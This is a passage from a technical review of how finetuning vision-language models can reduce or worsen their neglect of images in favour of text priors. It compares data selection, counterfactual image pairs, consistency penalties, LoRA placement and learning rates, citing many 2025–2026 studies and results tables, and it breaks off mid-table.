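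Counterfactual pairs address that problem. Suppose the same person collects 100 photographs and arranges them in 50 pairs, so that the same yes/no question has opposite answers for the two photographs in each pair. A pair counts as right only if both answers are right. A model that ignores the image gets no pairs right, and one that guesses at random gets about a quarter. If the finetuned model gets 30 of the 50 right (60%), the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%, well above both of those rates. If it gets 2 right, the interval runs from about 1% to 13%, so on most pairs the model either ignores the decisive detail or cannot make it out. The result is much clearer than in the original test, with half as many images, because at least one answer in every pair has to depend on the image.

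Detecting a change caused by finetuning is harder still, because it requires comparing two differences, each with its own error. To estimate this uncertainty, Zafar and colleagues resampled their 400 questions with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the scores each time. The advantage of a real over a shuffled image rose from 12.8 points in the original model to 16.5 in their own finetuned model, but the interval for the change included zero.

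### From small open models to the strongest ones

All these tests use only a model's answers, so they also work on models whose weights are not public. In November 2026, Vankadaru and DuTell ran their test with pictures that contradict expectation, including blurred and noisy versions, on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The error rates of the small open models don't carry over to closed models like these.

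Ma and colleagues compared 24 models on 4,500 multiple-choice questions about real but unusual scenes. They first recorded each model's answers without the images. For the questions a model got wrong, they then counted how often it gave the same answer with the image.

| Model | Kept its wrong no-image answer | Correct with the image | Share of errors that repeat the no-image answer |
|---|---|---|---|
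| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55% | 35% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 51% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 66% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 29% | 68% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 70% | 87% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that scale does not resolve the problem, but in every family of open models they tested, larger models repeated the wrong answer less often, except for one pair of large models with nearly equal rates. In Qwen2.5-VL, the overall rate fell from 63% with 3 billion parameters to 37% with 72 billion.

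The last column, calculated from the other two, hardly varies. Even a strong model's errors on these questions nearly always match the answer it gives without the image, whereas only a third would match if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. This doesn't show that the model ignored visual evidence it had, since the no-image answer is also a reasonable guess when a detail is hard to make out.

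The newest evidence suggests that most of the strongest models' mistakes are errors of perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with images. The questions were in groups of four close variants. The nine best models, led by GPT-6.2 Astra, answered all four variants correctly in four tries each for 83 to 97% of the text-only groups and 64 to 89% of the groups with images.

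Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as being off by one. A model that ignored the image would be unlikely to come that close so often, unless the usual number happened to be nearly right. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail. This resembles reliance on a text prior, although the 8% includes questions without images.

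Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones, so more reasoning did little for perception.

Another AI model assigned these categories after reading the wrong answers alongside the images, and a second one assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Neither could tell from the text whether a model had miscounted or had simply given the usual number, so some of the 73% may be cases where the model ignored the image rather than misperceived it. Kelly and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, not models finetuned on a narrow dataset, so their results don't rule out that a strong model would learn a text shortcut from a small, lopsided dataset.

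A dataset audit can also become outdated when a stronger model is used. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in the MIRAGE study Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70 to 80% of their usual scores on six benchmarks without any images. Part of this is luck, since guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, but knowledge also helps. Brown and colleagues found that larger language models scored higher on MMMU without the images, while size made no difference on VSI-Bench, where the useful patterns are specific to the dataset. If the questions rest on general knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter model may need the images to answer them when its successor does not, so the audit has to be repeated with the new model.

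## Choosing and altering the training examples

If an audit shows that the text alone predicts the answers in a dataset, developers can drop examples, reword them or add new ones. Dropping examples takes a little computing time, rewording them takes some editing, and adding them often requires new photographs and an expert to label them. Most studies of these methods used tens of thousands to millions of training examples, so they are better evidence of which changes help than of how much a change would help with a few hundred examples.

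### Keeping the examples that need the image

Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Selective Training for Large Vision Language Models via Visual Information Gain*, score each training example by how much the image helps a model predict the answer. The model processes the example twice, once with the image v and once with a copy v₀ that is too blurred to show anything recognisable. For an answer of T tokens, the score is

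G = (1/T) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | v₀, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)].

This visual information gain is the average loss per token without the image minus the average loss with it. The gain of a single token is the same difference for that token alone. In the training data of LLaVA-1.5, the word "white" had a gain of 3.59 in one answer, so the image multiplied its probability by 36. The word "of" had a gain of 0.01. An answer describing a white cat on the floor scored 0.92 with the right photograph, 0.41 with a photograph of a cat that didn't match the description, and −0.52 with a photograph of a dog.

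Lee and Hwang finetuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V-7B on sets of about 665,000 examples, 625,000 of them with images. They kept the 70% of image examples with the highest scores and used the lowest score in this group as a threshold for individual tokens. The model still received each answer in full, but only tokens whose gain reached the threshold counted in the loss. Two thirds of the answer tokens counted for LLaVA-1.5-7B and a fifth for the 13B model.

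All three models improved on every benchmark in the main comparison. They also relied less on misleading text. When a false description accompanied the image, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 42.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 36.8% to 42.9% for the 13B model and from 30.5% to 39.3% for ShareGPT4V-7B. Without the description, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Deng and colleagues got a larger effect by finetuning directly on misleading text, but selection requires no new examples.

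The table separates the effects of the two filters on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the last column, lower is better.

| Training examples | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | MMBench | Captions that name an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.0 | 28.6 | 65.5 | 52.9% |
| Random 70% | 58.5 | 27.3 | 56.0 | 53.1% |
| Top 70% | 58.7 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 52.1% |
| Top 70%, selected tokens only | 61.2 | 32.7 | 66.3 | 47.0% |
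| Top 50%, selected tokens only | 61.8 | 31.2 | 56.4 | 47.6% |
| Top 30%, selected tokens only | 60.9 | 34.0 | 56.9 | 48.7% |

Choosing examples by their gain worked better than choosing them at random. But without the token filter, the model did slightly worse than the fully trained one on LLaVA-Bench and much worse on MMBench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Lee and Hwang suggest that MMBench requires wide coverage of topics. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on the same top 70% of examples scored 57.6 without the token filter and 66.3 with it.

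### Why selection is risky with a small dataset

Cutting a dataset to 70 per cent of its size still leaves a large dataset if it started with 625,000 examples, but leaves only 14 examples if it started with 20. In a smaller sample, more text features match the answers by chance. With the 10,000 independent text features assumed in the earlier illustration, cutting from 20 examples to 14 would raise the expected number of useless features that match every answer from 0.01 to 0.6. The cut also removes images, and small datasets rarely have any to spare.

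A low score can also have two different causes. Suppose the answer is a single token. In one example, the model gives it a probability of 0.95 without the image and 0.96 with it, because the answer can be guessed from the question. In another, the probability rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, because the model can't yet recognise a hairline crack. The gains are 0.01 and 0.02, so a filter would treat the two almost alike, although the second example teaches a skill the model lacks. The loss without the image distinguishes them, since it is 0.05 in the first example and 0.69 in the second. With little data, it makes sense to consider dropping an example only when both the gain and the loss without the image are low.

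The score can also miss patterns in the dataset that make the image unnecessary, because Lee and Hwang compute it before supervised finetuning, when the model has not yet learned them. If most counting questions have the answer "2", the model may not favor that answer at first, and the image will seem to help a great deal. After a few passes over the data, the model may no longer need the image. The cross-validated text-only score from the dataset audit detects such patterns, so the two scores complement each other.

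Filtering tokens but not examples would keep every image. Lee and Hwang didn't test this, but it looks like the safer choice for a small dataset. A gentler version weights tokens differently in the loss instead of leaving some out. Scoring takes little compute. Lee and Hwang's full dataset took about six hours on eight consumer GPUs, or under a minute per thousand examples.

### Rewording questions that give the answer away

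An example with a low gain may only need a different question. "Where is the crack?" reveals that there is a crack, so a better question is "Is this part damaged, and if so, where?", which leaves the model to determine that from the photograph. If an inspector wrote the first question for damaged parts and "Is this part in order?" for sound ones, the model can distinguish the two classes by the wording alone. Using the same question for all photographs removes this difference and requires no new labels.

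In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how much such wording can contribute. They studied in-context learning, in which the model has to work out the task from a few solved examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Each prompt contained several images with their answers, followed by a final image without one. On two tasks that involved reading clocks and inferring arithmetic operations, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 78.3% with a task-specific instruction and 44.8% with a generic instruction to look at the examples and answer the final query.

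When the model first transcribed the images into text and then answered, it scored 99.8%. It could therefore extract what it needed from the images, but it didn't reliably infer the rule from them.

The drop varied widely by task. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 12.8% on the clock task but only from 86.1% to 76.7% on the arithmetic one, and on a task with shapes it rose from 81.0% to 95.8%. The average over all eleven tasks in the study fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. A specific instruction is also legitimate information, and a person would do worse without it too. The experiment shows that the model relied on the instruction instead of the example images, not that it ignored the image it was asked about.

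### Training without the cue

Shabtay and colleagues then built a training set of 23,578 puzzles in which no text states the rule. A puzzle might show three polygons, each labelled according to its number of sides, and ask for the label of a fourth. All the puzzles share one generic instruction. After one pass of LoRA finetuning, average accuracy on the eleven tasks with this instruction rose from 62.3% to 77.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 57.2% to 65.3% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, and from 37.7% to 55.7% for Granite-Vision-4.1-4B.

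To test whether hiding the rule mattered, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the same puzzles with the rule written into the prompt. The table shows the model's accuracy on five of the tasks when given four solved examples, and how much that accuracy fell when they shuffled the answers among those examples.

| Training | Accuracy | Loss when answers are shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 30.9 points |
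| Puzzles with the rule stated | 78.9% | 42.8 points |
| Puzzles with the rule hidden | 88.6% | 52.3 points |

Stating the rule removed almost half of the gain. The model trained without the cue lost more after shuffling, which shows that it depended more on how the example images and answers matched. Because the images, answers and training order were the same in both versions, this is good evidence that a textual cue can reduce what a model learns from images.

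The type of example mattered more than the number of images. Shabtay and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-13B on its original data plus either the puzzles or an equally large set of ordinary conversations about several images. Accuracy on the five tasks rose from 18.9% to 39.7% with the puzzles, but only to 21.5% with the conversations.

They also hid each example's answer with probability one half during training. Average accuracy stayed about the same, but the model became less sensitive to the prompt's format. Leaving out the instruction then lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the five tasks by 0.5 points, compared with 6.8 points after training without this step. A similar step in an ordinary dataset would be to leave out an inspector's accompanying note from half of the training examples, but no result here shows that this works for questions about single images.

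The audit should follow any rewording, because rewording can leave cues behind. Shabtay and colleagues report that a text-only Qwen3-8B scored near chance on their puzzles on average, but it scored 23.0% on the polygon puzzles, where chance was 7.1%, and 11.5% on the triangle puzzles, where chance was 4.5%. Below-chance scores on two other kinds of puzzle offset these results in the average. They didn't train the text-only model on the puzzles, and doing so might have uncovered more patterns.

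The new wording should still resemble what users will ask. If users will ask leading questions, the training set needs some too, including some with false assumptions, such as "Where is the crack?" with a photograph of an undamaged part.

### Adding images that reverse the answer

Sometimes the cue is part of the question itself and no rewording can remove it. The remedy then is to pair the same question with another image that requires a different answer. Here is an invented dataset about a part with two screws:

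| Photograph | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A (left screw missing) | Is the left screw missing? | Yes |
| A (left screw missing) | Is the right screw missing? | No |
| B (right screw missing) | Is the left screw missing? | No |
| B (right screw missing) | Is the right screw missing? | Yes |

With photograph A alone, a model can answer both questions by learning that "left" means yes and "right" means no. Photograph B reverses both answers, so any rule that uses only the question gets exactly two of the four answers right, and its average loss can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. A rule that uses only the photograph does no better, because each photograph has one "yes" and one "no", so the model has to combine the two inputs to improve on this.

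The gradient shows how this works during training. Let s be the model's score for "yes" relative to "no", and p the resulting probability of "yes". The error signal is again the prediction minus the target. For the question about the left screw, an undecided model has p = 0.5, so the error is −0.5 with photograph A and +0.5 with photograph B. A weight w that responds only to the question has the same effect on s in both cases, and its total gradient is

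−0.5 ∂s/∂w + 0.5 ∂s/∂w = 0.

A weight that responds to the empty screw hole affects s differently in the two photographs, so its gradients from the two examples don't cancel. Where gradients do cancel, they cancel exactly within one training step only if both examples are in the same batch, which is a reason to keep pairs together.

A single pair leaves other shortcuts open. If photograph B is darker than A, the model can learn to reverse its answers in dim light, which uses the image but ignores the screws. Several pairs with varied lighting and backgrounds make this less likely, as does editing one photograph to make the other. New photographs are often unnecessary, because an inspector who has labelled one photograph for a defect can often check the rest of the collection for the same defect in a few minutes.

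Pairing also changes how common each answer is. Suppose 2% of real parts lack a screw, but half of the training examples do. If the trained model assigns a 50% probability to a missing screw because the photograph is blurry, the true probability in the factory is about 2%. The test set should therefore include a sample in which defects are as common as in the factory, and the threshold for reporting a defect may have to be higher than 50%.

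Goyal and colleagues' balanced dataset is an early example of this approach. In a current VLM, such pairs remove the part of the text prior that comes from the finetuning set, but overcoming the part that comes from pretraining may require many more examples.

### Adding distractions that should not change the answer

Pairs train a model to change its answer when it should. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train models to keep the same answer when given an input irrelevant to the task. For image classification, they put an unrelated fact or a misleading description before the question. For text-only questions, they attach an unrelated photograph or a black or white image.

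Each altered example keeps its correct answer. A consistency penalty also pushes the model towards the same probabilities for the original and altered versions. If pₜ(k) is the probability of token k at position t for the original and p̃ₜ(k) the probability for the altered version, one form of the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

D = (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ pₜ(k) log [pₜ(k) / p̃ₜ(k)],

with a temperature setting that can smooth both distributions. If a misleading sentence moves a model from 90% "cat" and 10% "dog" to 50% each, the penalty is 0.37. The full method also includes adversarial training, which makes small changes to the internal vectors of the irrelevant input, chosen to increase the loss as much as possible.

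The table shows accuracy on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, with a misleading description in the prompt.

| Finetuning | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 17.5% | 97.2% |
| Ordinary visual questions | 46.3% | 23.1% | 95.7% |
| Mixture with altered examples | 99.0% | 56.1% | 99.5% |
| Same mixture with consistency penalty | 98.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

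Ordinary finetuning made LLaVA-1.5-7B more vulnerable to misleading text. Training on the altered examples alone solved the problem for this model, but InstructBLIP-7B also needed the penalty. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had little room to improve, so it is worth testing whether a newer model has this weakness before training against it.

These numbers overstate how well the method works, because the mixture included training images from Caltech-101 and the same kinds of misleading text. Cai and colleagues ran a harder test with food photographs and snippets of scanned text, neither of which the models had trained on. Training on the mixture with altered examples didn't by itself teach LLaVA-1.5-7B to ignore a new kind of distraction. The model scored 83.6% before finetuning and 83.5% after it, compared with 89.5% with the full method.

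Adding distractions to the text of a small dataset takes almost no effort, since a script can insert sentences from unrelated reports. But distractions don't remove a text shortcut in the question, which is the problem reversed pairs address. If "left" always goes with "yes", it still does after the script adds a sentence about the weather.

The penalty can also do harm if it applies to the wrong input. Penalising the model for changing its answer when the photograph changes is right for a question that needs only text, but for a question about the screws it would train the model to ignore the image. If every question in a dataset needs the photograph, the penalty should apply only to changes in irrelevant text.

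### Mixing in examples without images

Developers often add text-only examples to preserve a model's language skills, though more practice without images may strengthen the text prior. Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024), however, argue in *MLAN* that a model can learn to follow instructions from text and apply this to images. They joined an image encoder to Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained the connector on captions, and then finetuned on 186,000 examples, varying the share that was text-only. POPE, one of the five visual benchmarks, tests whether a model can tell if a photograph contains a certain object.

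| Text-only share | Examples with images | Visual average (3B / 8B) | POPE (3B / 8B) | Language average (3B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 175,000 | 57.5 / 59.5 | 80.1 / 79.9 | 58.7 / 65.5 |
| 25% | about 140,000 | 58.6 / 62.6 | 81.9 / 82.6 | 63.2 / 67.8 |
| 75% | about 47,000 | 59.1 / 62.3 | 83.2 / 81.8 | 64.5 / 71.6 |

Replacing most of the image examples with text hardly affected the visual scores and clearly improved the language scores. It also roughly halved the number of training tokens, from 117 million with 6% text to 60 million with 75%, because each image takes 576 tokens. In a finer comparison with the 3B model, making 12.5% of the data text-only raised both averages sharply. Larger shares raised the language average further, while the visual average peaked and then declined slightly.

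Some images were still necessary. The 3B model's visual average rose from 42.6 to 47.0 after finetuning on text alone, but to 57.6 after finetuning on image examples alone. Part of the gain from text probably came from learning to answer in the expected form, since the models had given the same answer to every yes/no question before finetuning.

Tu and colleagues started from language models without instruction training, which had much to learn from text-only examples. Their result therefore applies less clearly to a released VLM, which already follows instructions. They also measured scores, not how much the answers depended on the images. The POPE results are reassuring because POPE's questions are about what a photograph contains, but they don't replace a test with swapped or counterfactual images.

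Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?*, went further and left out all questions about images. Their model, ViFT, combines Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an image encoder. They trained it on 2.7 million examples, made up of captions and text-only instructions. On three benchmarks of visual mathematics it averaged 36.0, about the same as LLaVA-OneVision-7B (35.8), which was trained on 9.5 million examples. Removing the text instructions lowered ViFT's score on one of these benchmarks, MathVista, from 49.2 to 43.9.

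ViFT needs an extra step whenever it answers a question. In the upper half of its layers, the program replaces the internal vectors of the question's tokens with

h′ = h(v, x) + 0.1 h(x),

where h(v, x) comes from processing the image and question together, and h(x) from processing the question alone. Without this step, the MathVista score fell to 46.1, and the model mostly described the image whatever the question was. This is almost the reverse of visual neglect. The model had learned to describe images and to follow written instructions, but not to use an image to answer a particular question.

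Adding 200,000 simple questions about images raised the MathVista score from 49.2 to 55.4. On the benchmark's general visual questions, the score rose from 48.4 to 53.9, still below LLaVA-OneVision-7B's 58.7. The work by Liu, Zhou and colleagues gives some support to teaching reasoning skills with text, but it also shows why examples that connect a question to an image are hard to replace.

Neither study directly tested whether text-only data strengthens the text prior. Zafar and colleagues' medical results come closer, because one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on medical questions without images. But its accuracy rose far more with no image than with a grey one, so much of the gain may come from the model answering more often rather than from a stronger text prior.

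The subject of the text-only examples probably matters more than their share of the training data. Text-only questions about the same defects can teach the model which answer is usual, with no photograph to correct it. General writing or reasoning tasks don't have this problem because they contain no information about whether a screw is missing. Someone with a few hundred inspection photographs should therefore take the text-only examples from other subjects, and use the same counterfactual pairs to compare models trained with and without them.

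## Choosing which weights to train and how fast

The same training examples can increase or reduce visual neglect depending on which weights they change. Someone who finetunes a VLM can train only the connector, add LoRA to the language model, train the image encoder as well, or train everything. They also set the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each step. Researchers have mostly compared these options by accuracy or by how much the model forgets, and rarely by how much its answers depend on the image.

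### Training only the connector

The connector converts the image vectors without access to the question, so if the rest of the model stays frozen, training can't produce a direct rule such as answering "yes" whenever the question contains "left". But the connector can learn to add the same signal to every image's vectors, which affects the language model much like an instruction in the prompt. If most answers in the dataset are "no", that signal can make "no" more likely whatever the image shows.

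Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, joined a frozen image encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. They trained only a connector of about 50 million weights. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, the combined model scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, so training only a connector can be enough to make a language model use images.

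They then trained the connector further on 1,000 examples of a single visual task, such as finding matching points in two photographs, and repeated this for nine tasks. Accuracy on the corresponding task in BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, rose by 6 to 30 points. With Qwen3-32B as the language model, it rose for seven tasks and fell for two. GLM-5.2's average on the other 13 BLINK tasks never fell by more than 0.2 points. This is weak evidence against forgetting, because that average started between 39% and 42%, and guessing gives about 39%, so the model had little accuracy to lose.

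A model can also score low while using the image, so a low score alone isn't enough to conclude that it ignored the image. On BLINK questions that compare how much light two surfaces reflect, GLM-5.2 scored 28.4% with the image and 42.5% without it. The image must have changed many answers, mostly for the worse, because a model that followed its prior would have scored about the same both ways. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the result to the prior overriding visual information.

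Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, compared the options by finetuning Phi-3.5-vision, which has 4.2 billion parameters, on only 500 puzzles. Each puzzle had six images that shared a visual concept, six that lacked it, and a thirteenth to classify. They tested the model with the prompt layout used in training and with a new layout that grouped the images differently.

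| Weights trained | Training layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 79.4% |
| Connector | 90.2% | 73.8% |
| LoRA in the language model | 92.4% | 89.6% |
| LoRA in the language model and image encoder | 92.2% | 89.8% |

With the new prompt layout, the model with the retrained connector did worse than the original model. The connector had no access to the prompt, but what it learned worked only with one layout. All the puzzles require the images, so this failure is overfitting to the prompt, not visual neglect.

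### Adding LoRA to the language model

Applying LoRA to the language model changes how it processes both the image and the question, so finetuning can teach the model to use visual information it previously ignored, or to answer from the question's wording alone.

The puzzle experiment is an example of the first effect. Vompa and colleagues built a simple classifier that used only the image encoder's vectors. It averaged the vectors of the six images with the concept and of the six without it, then assigned the thirteenth image to the closer average. It was right 84% of the time, while the original VLM scored 59%. The encoder's vectors contained useful information that the language model wasn't using, and applying LoRA to the language model alone was enough to correct this. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports that training only the language model also improved accuracy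 on questions about diagrams, for every property tested.

Finetuning can harm how a model words its answers. *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026) reports that a VILA model finetuned with LoRA in its language model answered with competitive accuracy, but overfitted to the syntax of its training data and stopped explaining its answers. Training only the connector also made explanations rarer, but to a lesser extent.

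Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, tested directly whether the placement of LoRA affects reliance on the text prior. Ordinary LoRA adds its correction BAu at every position in the sequence. Their method, Image-LoRA, adds it only at the positions of the image vectors:

hⱼ = W₀uⱼ + mⱼBAuⱼ,

where uⱼ is the layer's input at position j, and mⱼ is 1 for an image vector and 0 for a text token. The method also restricts the correction to selected attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and to the matrices that determine what content later tokens receive from the image. In these language models, each position receives information only from earlier ones. If the image comes before the question, the correction therefore can't depend on the question's wording. This gives it the same protection as training only the connector,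 and presumably the same weakness, since it can still add a constant signal to every image.

The test used ViLP, a benchmark that pairs each question with one image showing the answer a reader would expect from the text and two images showing other answers. Luo and colleagues finetuned only on the expected images and tested on the others. Image-LoRA beat ordinary LoRA by 7.67%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the text tokens alone, because Image-LoRA also trains far fewer weights (about 0.6 million against 2.5 million in Qwen2.5-VL-7B), which could limit how well it learns a shortcut. The gap also doesn't show whether either method made the model more or less reliant on the prior than it was before finetuning.

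Image-LoRA was about as accurate as ordinary LoRA on tasks that need the image. After training on 1,000 screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B located the right button or menu in 37.35% of cases with Image-LoRA and 37.18% with ordinary LoRA, a difference of one question in 581. Before finetuning, the model scored 22.38%. When the researchers shrank the screenshots so that each produced fewer image vectors, ordinary LoRA did slightly better, scoring 20.48% against 18.24% for Image-LoRA.

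### Training the image encoder as well

If a frozen encoder's vectors don't distinguish a cracked part from an intact one, the model can reduce the loss only by learning from the wording or memorising incidental details of the photographs. Freezing the encoder could therefore make the model more likely to ignore the image, although no experiment described here measures that effect.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Boundaries of Vision Prior Knowledge in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested whether finetuning the language model can compensate for gaps in the encoder's knowledge. Given a photograph of a museum, for example, they ranked candidate names by how closely they matched the encoder's vector for the photograph. If the correct name ranked low, the encoder didn't know the museum. They then froze a CLIP encoder and finetuned the language model on roughly 2,000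 questions and answers. After finetuning, accuracy on subjects whose names ranked below about 3,000th fell by around a third in the versions built on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The size of this drop is uncertain because each test set had only about 600 questions, divided among several ranges of rank. They recommend first training the encoder to match photographs with names, and then finetuning the language model.

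Training the encoder isn't always worthwhile. It made no difference in the puzzle experiment, where the encoder already separated most of the images. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, it helped mainly with properties that the encoder represented weakly, and models did better on most of the others with the encoder frozen.

The encoder can also be left out by accident. Naseer, Azhar and Mahapatra (2026), in *Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains*, used a common LoRA setting that selects layers named "query" and "value". In BLIP, an older captioning model, only the text decoder has layers with those names, so the software adapted 48 modules there and none in the encoder, without any warning. Adding the encoder's layers raised BLEU-4, which measures overlap with reference captions on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.181 to 0.197 on underwater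 photographs, and also raised it on aerial and medical images. Printing the number of trainable weights in each part of the model before training would reveal this mistake.

Training all of BLIP worked much better than either version of LoRA on the underwater photographs, reaching 0.284 with only 2,223 training images. This may not hold for a current VLM, whose language model is far larger and has more capacity to memorise a small dataset.

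### Learning rate and forgetting

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, separated changes in the questions from changes in the images. They finetuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, always asking for the class of the image and offering four similar classes as options. They then tested it on four combinations:

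| | Familiar kind of image | Unfamiliar kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar question** | Other ImageNet photographs | Flowers, cars and other object collections |
| **Unfamiliar question** | Factual questions about what an ImageNet photograph shows | General benchmarks, including MMMU |

Accuracy on ImageNet started at 80.1%. The next table gives the final accuracy and the change, in points, on unfamiliar images.

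| Weights trained | Learning rate | ImageNet accuracy | Familiar question, unfamiliar image | Both unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | 10⁻⁵ | 91.56% | −16.56 | −33.64 |
| Whole language model | 10⁻⁶ | 91.37% | +1.06 | −1.51 |
| LoRA in the language model | 10⁻⁴ | 91.08% | +0.46 | −2.97 |
| Whole image encoder | 10⁻⁵ | 91.08% | −9.90 | −2.76 |
| Whole image encoder | 10⁻⁶ | 90.96% | −1.36 | +0.49 |
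| Connector | 10⁻⁵ | 89.68% | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| Connector | 10⁻⁶ | 86.86% | +0.26 | +0.05 |

The paper labels the fourth column as unfamiliar questions about familiar images, but the values match those it gives elsewhere for familiar questions about unfamiliar images. Reducing the learning rate tenfold prevented nearly all of the forgetting in the language model and lowered the ImageNet score by only 0.2 points. LoRA had a similar effect, even at a much higher learning rate.

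Neither precaution helped with unfamiliar questions about familiar images. Accuracy on the factual questions fell from 53.35% to 42.95% even at the low learning rate. To find out why, Li and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with the name of the photographed class. A question about an animal's habitat might then offer the animal's name as an option. This lowered the original model's accuracy by 11 points, to 42.05%, and the finetuned model's by 37 points, to 5.55%. The finetuned model had learned to choose the class name whatever the question.

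*How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) also attributes much apparent forgetting to a bias towards the new task's answer format. It reports little forgetting from training only the attention matrices or only the earlier matrices of each feed-forward layer.

Li and colleagues corrected the problem by mixing in other data. When half of the training examples came from LLaVA's general instruction set, accuracy on the factual questions improved markedly, and ImageNet accuracy stayed within about a point. A larger share brought no further gain. Adding flower photographs with the same classification question helped only slightly, while adding questions about text in images helped more, so variety in the questions evidently mattered more than variety in the images.

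These experiments measure forgetting, not visual neglect. Li and colleagues didn't test the model with missing or swapped images, and a model can keep its MMMU score while using the images less, because text alone is enough to answer many of the questions. The test with class names is also ambiguous. The finetuned model clearly neglected the question, but it could have picked the class name either because it recognised the photograph or because that option looked out of place.

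The training data also differ from a dataset with a text shortcut, because every photograph came with the same question, which therefore could not predict the answer. A low learning rate doesn't by itself favour good use of the image over reliance on the text prior, because it helps a model keep whatever it already does.

With 0.25% of the photographs, or about 3,200, ImageNet accuracy rose to only 82.0% at the low learning rate and 81.8% at the high one. The comparison by dataset size covers accuracy on the trained task but does not measure forgetting.

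### Balancing the gradients

Some methods adjust the gradients during training instead of freezing part of the model. They are meant to correct the unimodal phase and similar imbalances, on the theory that an input with small gradients will remain underused. *See-Saw Modality Balance* (2025) rescales the gradients of the two inputs and projects them to reduce conflicts between them. In *Dynamic Mixture of Curriculum LoRA Experts for Continual Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2025), Ge, Wang and colleagues use gradient sizes to divide a fixed number of LoRA modules between the encoder and the language model. They found that the encoder changed more on some tasks and the language model on others. Their method estimates this from about 1% of the data, which would be three examples in a set of 300.

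Wei, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto LoRA*, applied balancing to Emu2, a model with 37 billion parameters that generates images as well as text. It therefore has two losses, one for each kind of output. Let g_T and g_I be their gradients with respect to the same LoRA weights. The method computes their cosine similarity and the ratio of their lengths:

c = g_T·g_I / (‖g_T‖ ‖g_I‖), r = ‖g_T‖ / ‖g_I‖.

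If c is negative, a step that helps one output can harm the other. The method then takes the weighted average λg_T + (1 − λ)g_I with the smallest possible length, which gives

λ = (g_I − g_T)·g_I / ‖g_T − g_I‖²,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. (The formula printed in the paper interchanges the two weights.) Suppose g_T = (10, 0) and g_I = (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (9.4, 0.8), and a small training step based on it would lower the text loss but raise the image loss. The formula gives λ = 0.06 and a combined gradient of about (0.06, 0.75), which lowers both. If the gradients don't conflict but r exceeds a threshold, the method stretches the shorter one to the length of the longer one and adds them.

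Wei and colleagues found that text gradients were larger than image gradients on three of four tasks, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The imbalance was strongest in the lower layers of the language model, but image gradients were larger in the connector. GPT-4o scored the outputs from 1 to 5. The largest gain was in image quality on a task that mixed text and images, which rose from 1.96 to 2.84 (reported as 44.9%). Text quality on that task fell from 1.70 to 1.57. A model trained only to generate images scored 2.10 for image quality, so the whole gain is hard to explain as recovery of what joint training had suppressed.

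This does little for a VLM that only writes answers, because it has no image loss to balance against the text loss. The score barely changed (1.22 to 1.24) on writing text from an image, the task closest to question answering.

In a model with a single loss, researchers can instead compare the gradients of two groups of weights. Naseer and colleagues did this for BLIP's text decoder and image encoder. Early in joint training, the average gradient per weight was four to nine times as large in the decoder as in the encoder. They tested methods of reducing this imbalance to see whether captions improved. One method rescaled the gradients at every step to make the average sizes equal. The table shows BLEU-4 scores and, in brackets, the decoder's total gradient length divided by the encoder's at the end of training. Because the decoder has more weights, a ratio of 1.37 means equal gradients per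 weight.

| Method | Underwater | Aerial | Medical |
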